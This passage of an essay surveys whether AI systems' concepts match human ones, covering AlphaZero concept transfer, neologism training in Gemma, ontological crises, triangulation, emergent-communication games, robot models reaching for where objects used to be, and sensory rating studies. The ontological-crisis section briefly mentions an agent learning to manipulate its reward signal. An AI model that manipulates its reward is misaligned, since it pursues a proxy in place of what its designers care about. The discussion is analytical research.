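Cappelen and Dever propose two ways of dealing with such a concept. The first is bridging, which means finding a human concept that is similar, overlaps with it or plays a corresponding role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so neither translates the other exactly, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand the speaker well enough. The second is integration, in which people add the machine's concept to their own language.

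Integration can be superficial. Suppose people coin the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". They can use the word immediately but understand it no better than a foreign phrase they can only quote. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, in the way that "elm" means elms even for a speaker who can't recognise one. It is uncertain whether people can achieve this by deferring to a machine, because deferring may involve treating the other party as a person who knows more.

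### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts, because the whole board is visible to both people and machines, and the machines play better. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nonetheless found counterparts to many human chess concepts that researchers could read from its network.

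Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

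minimise Σ|*v*ᵢ| such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activity at step *t* of the better and worse lines. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of *v* at zero, which should remove irrelevant information. The inequality was reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a second AI system got better at playing positions involving the concept after seeing examples of it. It was novel if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

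In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them through examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and each did better afterwards.

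Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster who finds the same moves as AlphaZero may still have a concept with a different extension. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that human principles discourage, so they may be less alien than the factor Cappelen and Dever imagine. The first filter kept only candidates that another system could learn from examples. Some of the discarded candidates may have been concepts that nobody could teach, though many may have been meaningless directions.

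### Coining new words

Chess players can learn a concept from examples without having a name for it, but people need a word to discuss a concept or use it in instructions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin words both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word, with its own vector, to the model's vocabulary. They then showed the model questions that ended with a request for the kind of answer the word was meant to describe, paired with answers of that kind, such as single sentences. Training changed only the new word's vector.

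They taught seven concepts in this way, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. To score each word, they measured how far it moved the model's answers from their usual form towards the training examples. If the model normally wrote 43 sentences and the examples averaged one, a word that brought the average down to 22 would score 50%. The new words scored 92% on average, and only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%.

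They also asked the model what its new words meant. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had seen only examples of them and no description. They tested such explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words. The explanations scored 83% on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

When asked for a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma unexpectedly suggested "lack". When the researchers requested "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so an ordinary word can affect these models in a way that people wouldn't predict from its meaning. The test shows only that "lack" shortens the models'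 answers, which doesn't establish that the word refers to brevity for them.

The experiments are better evidence about teaching human concepts to machines than about learning machine concepts, because people chose all seven concepts. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability. In a later summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt acknowledges that nobody yet knows when a model can explain its new words. A fluent explanation therefore isn't enough to show what a machine concept covers, and researchers would still have to test the explanation on further cases.

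### When a system's own concepts change

A translation that works today may fail after the system learns more. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Once it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp boundaries, it needs a new way to decide which states count as success.

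Its designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers care about the region's temperature, and the signal is only a proxy, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, and *φ* converts each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The new goal is then *U* applied to the result of *φ*. To find *φ*, a computer searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

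De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that his program found matched the ends with each other and split the middle square:

| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
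| Square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal had been the old square 3 | 0 | 0 | About 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal stays the same because the agent can recognise the right-hand end in either model. A goal of standing on the old third square would have become ambiguous, as the bottom row shows. De Blanc admits that the method is improvised, works only for models with a limited number of states, and takes too much calculation for large ones.

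An agent's goals may survive a change in its model of the world if they are defined in terms of natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they are connected, then any natural latent in the old theory will have a counterpart in the new one. Temperature should therefore have a counterpart in quantum physics, although the agent would have to stop defining it in terms of classical atoms.

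Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists explained burning by oxygen instead. A goal of preventing fires would have been easy to carry over to the new theory, but to carry over a goal of keeping phlogiston inside wood, someone would have had to decide whether anything in the new chemistry counted as phlogiston. Even if the new model has a counterpart for fire, the goal must refer to that counterpart rather than to a proxy for it, and researchers call the difficulty of ensuring this the pointers problem.

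## Do a body and a shared environment settle what a system's concepts refer to?

A person and a model trained only on text share only the text, so anything they both respond to has already been put into words by someone. A person and a robot in the same room can both respond directly to a fire, notice how the other responds, and correct each other when they disagree. One might hope that sharing an environment in this way settles what the robot's "fire" state refers to.

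### Two creatures and a cow

In *Externalisms*, Davidson asks why a belief about a cow is about the cow, and not about another link in the chain of causes that runs from the big bang to the stimulation of the believer's nerves. He answers by adding a second creature that reacts to the same cow. The two creatures share the cow, which stands where their lines of sight cross, but not the light entering their eyes or the activity in their brains. Davidson calls this triangulation.

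Davidson doesn't think matching reactions are enough. All the sunflowers in a field turn towards the sun, but they have no concept of it. The creatures must also observe each other's reactions. If one says "cow" whenever a cow is in view, the other comes to expect this and can notice when the first says it in front of a fake cow. Davidson holds that without this contrast between the usual case and the exception, there would be dispositions but no mistakes, and therefore no concepts. He presents triangulation as necessary for thought, but not sufficient.

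Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, separates two problems that triangulation might solve. The distance problem is whether a creature responds to something in the world or to something closer, such as the stimulation of its own senses. The aspect problem is which part or feature of the thing it responds to, for example a table or its colour, surface or shape. Davidson thought that two lionesses hunting a gazelle together could solve the distance problem without language. Verheggen doubts that the distance problem needed solving, and argues that only creatures who talk to each other can solve the aspect problem, by settling disagreements in a way that isn't just up to one of them.

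When a person and a robot both turn towards a burning log, their turning doesn't show whether a "fire" state in either of them refers to combustion or to visible flames. The log is burning, flaming, hot and orange, and each of them could be responding to any of these properties.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that a second observer doesn't solve the distance problem either. Two people watching the news may exclaim at the same moment. The picture on the screen, the broadcast signal, the events in the studio and the reported event all caused both exclamations. People choose among these causes by what stands out to them, and they assume that the same things stand out to others. Ludwig considers this assumption well founded for other human beings, but it is empirical and could be false of a creature with different senses. A robot with an infrared camera might be such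 a creature.

Ludwig also doubts that discovering a mistake requires another person. Someone who thinks she sees a man on a hillside can walk closer, find that it is a withered tree, and correct herself on her own. A robot could do the same by approaching an apparent fire and measuring its heat. This is a reason to think a body matters even if Davidson is wrong that another person is needed.

### A room with four switches

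Ludwig's objection is serious for a theory of how thought is possible, but less so for an experimenter, who can separate the shared causes instead of waiting for them to occur separately.

Suppose researchers build a room in which they can switch flame, smoke, heat and orange light on and off independently. A blue alcohol flame behind heatproof glass, with its fumes piped away, supplies flame without the other three. A smoke machine, an electric heater and an orange lamp supply the rest. The four switches allow 16 combinations. For each one, the researchers record whether the robot's "fire" state is active and whether a person who doesn't know the settings says there is a fire.

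In an invented result, the robot's state is active whenever the orange lamp is on. The person says "fire" whenever she sees a flame, and also when there is both smoke and heat, because something might be smouldering. The effect of a switch is the share of "fire" responses when it is on minus the share when it is off:

| Switch | Effect on the robot's state | Effect on the person's judgement |
|---|---|---|
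| Flame | 0 | 0.75 |
| Smoke | 0 | 0.25 |
| Heat | 0 | 0.25 |
| Orange light | 1 | 0 |

The robot and the person agree in eight of the 16 combinations, no better than chance. In an ordinary house, where the four causes usually occur together, they would agree almost every time.

In two of the combinations, the person mistakes the smoke machine and heater for a smouldering fire. As in any behavioural test, the researchers should let her and the robot look again before comparing their answers, and should also let them correct each other. If the person says "that's only a lamp", the robot's state might stop responding to that lamp, or to every orange light without a flame. The researchers could use the remaining combinations to find out which of these had happened.

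Researchers can't separate combustion from the appearance of flame in this room, because every flame in it is real. They would have to add smouldering peat, which burns without a flame, and a good LED imitation, which looks like a flame without burning. However many causes they add, they still can't test for one that they have no way to turn on and off.

### Agents that agreed on the wrong thing

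Since the 1990s, machines have played reference games, which have the structure of Davidson's triangle. In the Talking Heads experiment, the computer scientist Luc Steels had software agents look through cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One agent picked a shape and named it with an invented word, and another guessed which shape it was. The agents came to favour words that led to correct guesses, and gradually built up a common vocabulary. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) describes simulated agents that developed both colour categories and names for them.

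Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined what neural networks name when they learn to communicate about realistic photographs. They rebuilt a game from Lazaridou et al. (2017) in which two networks, a Sender and a Receiver, get the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender's input indicates which photograph is the target, and it sends the Receiver one of 100 symbols. The Receiver gets the photographs in random order and picks one, and both networks earn a reward if it picks the target. In a harder version, the Receiver gets different photographs of the same two kinds, such as another beaver and another bayonet.

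The photographs covered 463 kinds of thing. The agents received each one as 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network trained to sort pictures by kind. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to keep the similarities in those numbers. To check, they calculated how similar every pair of test images was for the Sender, for the Receiver and in the original numbers, then correlated the three sets of similarities.

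In the easier game, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. The Sender's similarities correlated with the Receiver's at 0.98, but each agent's correlated with the original ones at only 0.33. For the Sender, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original numbers to −0.27, while the similarity between a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

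Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers, which depict nothing. Guessing would succeed half the time, and the best run of each version did much better:

| Version used in training | Same photographs | Different photographs of the same kinds | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

For more than 99% of the noise pairs, the Sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. This suggests that the agents were comparing the two inputs, as if a symbol meant "the one with more of this", rather than naming what either one showed.

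The symbols probably carried some information about kinds. Agents trained on the harder game succeeded 83% of the time when they had no photograph in common, so their symbols must have reflected something that two pictures of beavers share. But only 19 of the 100 runs of that game succeeded at all. In both games, the agents responded to a common cause, adjusted to each other and ended up in close agreement, but not on anything a person would have pointed to. Davidson could reply that the agents had no way to dispute a case, so they never reached the kind of exchange that Verheggen thinks is necessary.

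*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) treats the result as unsurprising, because the agents could succeed by giving each image something like a hash code, a short string computed from a file's raw data that reveals nothing about what the file depicts. In the study's game, the Receiver has to find the target among 128 images. The study varied the image processing and the rules to find out what would make the messages reflect the content of the pictures. One remedy is to show the Receiver a different picture of the same kind of thing, because two photographs of beavers would have unrelated hash codes. Adding more images is less promising, since a longer code can tell any number of them apart.

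### Robots that reach for the old place

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the butter", and outputs movements for a robot arm. It usually begins as a model of images and text and then learns from demonstrations. The leading models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, and they changed the test scenes. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still reached for the dressing. Moving the target reduced most success rates to around zero, although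 π0.5, one of the stronger models, succeeded 38% of the time on one set of tasks.

Changing the request had a similar effect. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the models had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. *LangGap* (2026) explains why they could ignore the words. LIBERO typically has one task for each table layout, so the picture is enough to determine the task. LangGap includes several tasks for the same layout. *InstructMove* (2026) also uses scenes in which the picture alone doesn't reveal the target, and it scores finding the right object separately from handling it. This matters for reference because a robot that drops the butter may still have identified it correctly.

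Learning to control a body may weaken a system's understanding of words. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), robot models rarely reached for the wrong object when the researchers either added distracting objects or worded a request so that it required common sense, but they often did when the researchers did both. PaliGemma, an image-and-text model that some robot models build on, had shown considerable understanding of such requests before any robot training. Either the robot training had damaged this ability or something else was overriding it.

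Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three models went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had been in training. For these models, the word "butter" worked much like "the place where the butter used to be", a proxy concept that matches the intended one only while the butter stays in that place.

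The researchers then looked at attention, a measure of how strongly a model's processing of one item draws on another. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention from an object's name did not follow the object when it moved. In π0.5, attention did follow the object, and was 6.4 times as strong there as on the average part of the image, but the arm still usually returned to the object's old location.

An instruction can affect π0.5's movements in two ways. On the image route, the representation of the picture takes in information from the words, and the part of the model that plans movements draws on that representation. On the direct route, that part draws on the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately in 200 trials with moved targets:

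| Condition | Trials in which the arm reached the moved target |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 of 200 |
| Image route blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

With the objects in their training places, the model reached the target in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route. So the model had one process that followed the object and another that followed a place, and ordinary tests could not distinguish them because both led to the same spot. The image route more plausibly involves a concept of butter, but the direct route had more influence over where the arm went.

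Zhang and colleagues raised the share of moved targets that π0.5 reached from 22.0% to 52.6% on one set of tasks, without retraining, by amplifying the effect of the image route and subtracting that of the direct one. Strengthening the whole instruction was less successful. With the alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's place. Neither correction helped with the barbecue sauce, where the model attended to the requested object little more than to others. A model can therefore make the same mistake because it hasn't located the object or because it has located it but acts on something else.

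A system whose attention follows the butter could still be tracking only a yellow packet. A tester could check this by hiding part of the packet, changing its colour, or putting margarine in the same wrapper.

### Why training leaves some distinctions open

If two rules lead a robot to act differently in a fraction *q* of its training episodes, and each episode earns a reward between 0 and 1, the rules' average rewards can differ by at most *q*. In LIBERO, "go to the butter" and "go to where the butter usually is" almost never lead to different actions, so the reward does little to train a robot to follow one rather than the other. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, agents can earn the full reward by using any property that distinguishes the two pictures, even one unrelated to beavers.

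Even when a task rewards the right distinction, a system can learn an easier cue instead. A robot might learn to put out fires over 10,000 episodes, in 50 of which the presence of orange light doesn't match the presence of fire. If the robot follows the light, it will be wrong 0.5% of the time. If its heat sensor gives a false reading in 2% of episodes, relying on heat will make it wrong four times as often. Training will then favour the light, even though heat is more closely connected with combustion. If the designers add enough orange lamps to raise the number of mismatches to 1,000, following the light will be wrong 10% of the time, and training will favour heat instead.

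Training can reward a system for drawing more distinctions if the system has a body. A robot can feel that an LED fireplace is cold and find that water doesn't put it out. But these facts affect what the robot learns only if its training includes LED fireplaces and penalizes its mistakes about them.

### Whether reference requires a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. In a post about their paper, they add that a model with image input may represent only patterns of pixels unless it has the right learning history. They are more hopeful about recent vision-language-action models, such as the π series. Training such a model can preserve an internal state because that state helps the model choose actions that change the world in the intended way.

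The experiments on π0.5 support their claim that a body is not sufficient, at least for sharing a human concept. Training connected seeing, moving and succeeding, but the model partly retained a record of places on a table. A state that tracks such a place is about the world, so it could meet their conditions for reference while referring to something other than butter. Zhang and colleagues also examined PaliGemma before any robot training and found that its attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. A model without a body can apparently locate a named object in a picture, although that doesn't establish what its concept refers to.

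In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) require perception and action for meaningful thought, but not actual contact with the world, so they allow that a brain in a vat could have meaningful thoughts. They say a thinker needs representations of sensing and moving that it treats as coming from outside, and must try to explain them with a model of an external world. They deny that language models do this, including models that accept images.

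That denial is open to question. A chatbot that asks for another photograph because glare has hidden a label seems to treat the picture as the effect of something in front of a camera. In any case, the requirement concerns whether a system has thoughts, so meeting it wouldn't settle what those thoughts are about. A robot could meet it and still explain its sensations with a model of the world that puts fires and orange lamps in the same category.

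### Worlds built for testing

Oved and colleagues propose studying these questions with simulated agents in virtual worlds, using software from the video game industry. On their platform, VoxWorld, researchers can choose an agent's senses, its learning methods, and the physics of its world. In one example, two simulated toddlers, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes outside a house at night. Each creates a mental file for the unknown kind of animal and stores the animal's likely features in it.

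Philosophers would usually ask whether Abby and Billy share the concept of a coyote. Oved and colleagues think researchers can do without this question, because they can see every animal, every file and every connection between them. They would describe the particular representation in each child instead of a concept that both possess. One can still ask whether the two files respond to the same animals, but a virtual world makes that question much easier to answer, because the researchers put the animals there and know which ones are coyotes.

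In a virtual version of the room with four switches, researchers could create flames that give off no heat, or objects that change their appearance at an arbitrary time. They could run every combination thousands of times without heatproof glass, a smoke machine or the risk of a fire.

The disadvantage is that the programmers decide what counts as a fire. Their fire might be just a moving image and a temperature value, with nothing that burns. Training in such a world can give a state the function of tracking the image or the number. Whether the same state would track combustion in a real kitchen depends on which features of fire the programmers included. If nothing in the virtual world smoulders, training there gives the robot no reason to count smouldering peat as fire. LIBERO is also a virtual world, and the robots learned their shortcuts from scenes its designers built.

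### Repairing a mismatch during joint work

People rarely agree on the boundaries of their concepts before they start a job together. They usually notice a mismatch when one of them does something the other didn't expect. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but she wanted bold shapes and less text. If she then asks for something "less childish", the system may change the colours and leave all the text.

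They suggest that the system should display its interpretation of the request, so that the client can correct the interpretation instead of correcting one poster after another. The system would list the features it treats as relevant, the preferred value of each, how they depend on each other, the limits on them and which matter most. The client could then see that the amount of text was missing from the list and add it.

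A ranger could use the same method with a robot that patrols a moor. If the robot listed flames and orange light as the signs of fire, she would see immediately that it had left out smoke and hot ground, and they could agree on the signs before any peat caught fire. This is closer than pointing to what Verheggen has in mind, because the ranger and the robot would be discussing which features count.

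The proposal's designers developed their framework from earlier research and worked examples. They aim only for enough agreement to complete the current task, so a repair that works for one poster may leave differences that affect the next. They also don't assume that the displayed interpretation reveals the system's internal state. For example, a robot like π0.5 could accurately describe the butter it had located while its arm moved towards an empty part of the table.

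## Where do the tests fail for a system without a body?

In the room with four switches, researchers can light a real flame and leave everything else as it was. If a system has no sensors, they can only tell it in writing that there is a flame and read its reply. This weakens the tests, because the researchers can vary only their descriptions of fire, and the system may have learned the right answers from what other people wrote. If the researchers and the system disagree, there is also no fire that both can examine.

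### Changing the description instead of the fire

Suppose a tester sends a system the message "Smoke is coming out of the ground near the quarry" on two different days. On Monday, peat really is burning there. On Tuesday, she has made the report up. The system receives the same words both times, so the state of the moor makes no difference to how it responds:

*P*(response | message, fire) = *P*(response | message, no fire)

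A fire can affect a system without a body only by changing what somebody writes. A tester can still use minimal pairs to learn, for example, whether the system's "fire" state follows descriptions of combustion or of flames. But she can't distinguish a state that refers to fire from one that refers to reported fire, meaning whatever the text presents as a real fire. If she adds that a report of a fire was false, either state should become inactive, because her correction is also part of the text. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, since the passages that researchers use to label a feature are descriptions too.

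This doesn't show that the state refers to reported fire. Someone who read the two messages on her phone would respond the same way to both, and her concept would still refer to fire. According to teleosemantics, the system's state might also refer to fire and be mistaken on Tuesday. But the tester can take the person to the quarry and see what she does there. No further message to the system could show whether its state refers to fire or to reported fire.

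### Answers that are already in the text

Safety manuals warn that burning alcohol can be hard to see in daylight. A model that has learned this warning can correctly classify an invisible alcohol flame as a fire, whether its "fire" state refers to combustion or to what people write about fire.

A right answer is weak evidence that a system's state refers to combustion if a system whose state refers to what people write about combustion would probably give the same answer. Suppose the first system would get 98% of the questions right and the second 97%. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of combustion by 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01. If the answers are independent, a hundred right answers multiply the odds by less than three. With questions that the second system would get right only half the time, ten right answers would multiply the odds by more than 800. Such questions are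 hard to find because people have already written about most of the cases a tester is likely to think of.

People write less about some parts of experience than others, so a model that relies on text should do worse on those. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by asking four models to rate words that people had rated in two large surveys. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models rated 4,442 English words for how much people experience what each word describes through six senses and through movements of five body parts. They also rated those words and about 1,100 others for seven properties not tied to a particular sense, such as how good or exciting something is.

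For each property, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other:

| Kind of property | Comparisons (properties × models) | Comparisons with no evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes for the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Even its average ratings correlated with people's at only 0.66 for hand and arm movements, compared with 0.93 for how good or bad things are.

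Images seem to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in the properties that people associate with vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How strongly people associate a property with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between properties. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't establish that images caused the improvement.

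The models at first responded that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues changed "you" in the question to "human beings". The question was then about people, and text can help to answer it. A rating of how strongly people smell fire also isn't a judgement about which things are fires. The low scores are evidence that the models' conceptions differ from people's, but they don't show whether the extensions differ too.

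Newer models come closer to human ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 751 nouns and 14 properties. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. That average covers emotion and quantity as well as the senses. In two small Gemma models examined more closely, agreement with people on the sensory ratings was still far below the human level.

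Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the responses into types such as emotions and word associations. No model's correlation with people on this task exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated human level of 0.97. A model can therefore give ratings fairly similar to people's and still produce very different associations when the task is open-ended.

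A good match with human ratings doesn't require sensors either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings, then tested it on other words. The correlation between word similarities calculated from the model's ratings and those calculated from people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.577. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that the model had partly learned how to produce ratings. A future model that matches people well may only have learned more of their answers.

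### What people blind from birth know

Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts appear to require considerable sensory and bodily experience. People blind from birth show how much someone can learn without one sense. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Each person rated about 2,000 pairs, which included verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs for giving off light.

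The two groups' judgements of verbs of seeing were indistinguishable. Blind participants also told "blaze" from "glow" by how strong the light is, and from "flash" by how steady it is. Bedny and colleagues recount an earlier study of Kelly, a blind four-year-old who held out her hands when someone told her to look. When the researchers asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket.

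Knowledge of colour seems to vary more. In earlier studies, some blind adults judged the similarities between colours much as sighted people do, while others judged them very differently. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, studied what blind people understand about the colours of things. According to a National Eye Institute summary (2021), people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

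The closest comparison with the models comes from Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. They asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns for each sense. Like Xu and colleagues, they asked about "people" instead of "you". The average vision rating was 4.09 out of 5 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one. Word by word, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.55 for vision and 0.94 for smell. For example, blind participants rated kerosene 2.47 for vision, while sighted participants rated it 0.84.

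Both groups were presumably thinking of the same liquid. So these studies, like the tests of language models, mostly measure conceptions. They are good evidence that a person can know a lot about something without the sense other people use to detect it. A blind customer who asks for a red scarf still means the same colour as the shop assistant does, as did the colour-blind customer buying red paint.

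The evidence is much weaker for a system that has no senses. The blind customer can hold the scarf while the assistant describes it, and she has touched, heard and moved among the things that sighted people talk about. She has also learned from far less language than GPT-3. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Her other senses may partly explain why she needed less.

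*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) quotes a thought experiment by the twelfth-century scholar Ibn Tufayl. A blind man knows his city well enough to walk through it without a guide, but knows colours only from what people have told him. When he gains his sight, everything looks as he had believed it would. The man can check his beliefs about colour against the city itself, but a system that has only text can't.

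### No object to examine together

A child at a farm calls a goat a cow, and her parent says, "No, that's not a cow, it's a goat." Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, use this example to show how learning a word can lead a child to form a new concept. The child can see that the goat is smaller than a cow, with a longer head and perhaps a beard, so her parent doesn't have to mention these differences. A tester who corrects a system in writing has to describe the goat, and the description includes only the differences the tester thought of.

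Disagreements are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the ground on a moor is hot and smoking, and the system denies that there is a fire. It may believe that nothing is burning, or it may accept that peat is burning underground but not count that as a fire. Two people could dig up the peat and see it glow, and if they still disagreed, it would probably be about what counts as a fire. The tester can only tell the system to assume that the peat is burning. If it still denies that there is a fire, she may wonder whether it takes "burning" to require flames. She can explain that word too, but the system might understand the words in her explanation differently.

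Lake and Murphy hold that a word points to a concept, which perception and action connect to the world. In their example, someone at dinner says, "That knife is dirty." The speaker has to recognise the knife and choose the right word for it. A listener may understand the remark as a request, work out which knife the speaker means, and fetch a clean one. They argued in 2021 that language models of the time were too weakly linked to perception, action and people's goals to be good theories of word meaning in humans.

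Someone who hears about the dirty knife over the telephone can't replace it, yet she understands the sentence. Lake and Murphy's requirement is therefore more plausible as a claim about what a thinker can do in general than as a claim about every conversation. Fetching the right knife would be better evidence than describing knives correctly, because the listener has to pick out a particular object. Some AI systems can now pass tests of that kind with other objects.

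### Files, numbers and words

An agent is a system that can carry out actions, such as running commands on a computer. If it can open and edit files, it and its tester can both access the same files. The tester can write a random eight-digit number in a file called "budget" and ask the agent what the number is, without telling it anything about the number. No training text contains the answer, and the agent has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it, so a correct answer is very good evidence that the file itself affected the response.

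She can then distinguish between the things the agent's "file" state might refer to. If she swaps the names of the budget and staff rota files and asks the agent to delete the budget figures, it will delete the rota if it goes by names alone. If she deletes a file but leaves it in an old list of the folder's contents, she can see whether the agent relies on the list or tries to open the file. If she and the agent disagree about what a file contains, they can both open it.

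The agent still receives the results of its commands as text, so a tester could deceive it with invented results. But she can check the disk independently, and she can make the file differ from any single report of it. The state might still refer to whatever all possible commands would report. This makes little practical difference for a file, which is something that programs store and read, but it matters for a fire, because every report of a fire could be false.

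Tests that work for files don't work for everything connected with a computer. An agent that queries a server has access to the same online service as its tester, but not to the machine that runs it. If that machine caught fire, the agent might receive the same error as if somebody had unplugged it.

Testing concepts of numbers and words doesn't even require an agent. A message can contain the word "ash", or five copies of it, but it can only describe a fire. A tester can ask how often "ash" occurs in a paragraph she has just written, or whether a random twelve-digit number is divisible by seven. It is very unlikely that anyone has written down the answer, and both she and the system can work it out. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word, but that doesn't show that it is referring to a different word.

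### Cameras and other sensors

A camera lets a fire affect the system without anyone describing it. The tester can light an alcohol flame, say nothing, and see how the system responds. That scene isn't in the training data, and if she and the system disagree about it, she can refer to an object on the left of the picture. Researchers could run the separable-causes test on a system with no limbs by giving it a live feed from a camera and a heat sensor.

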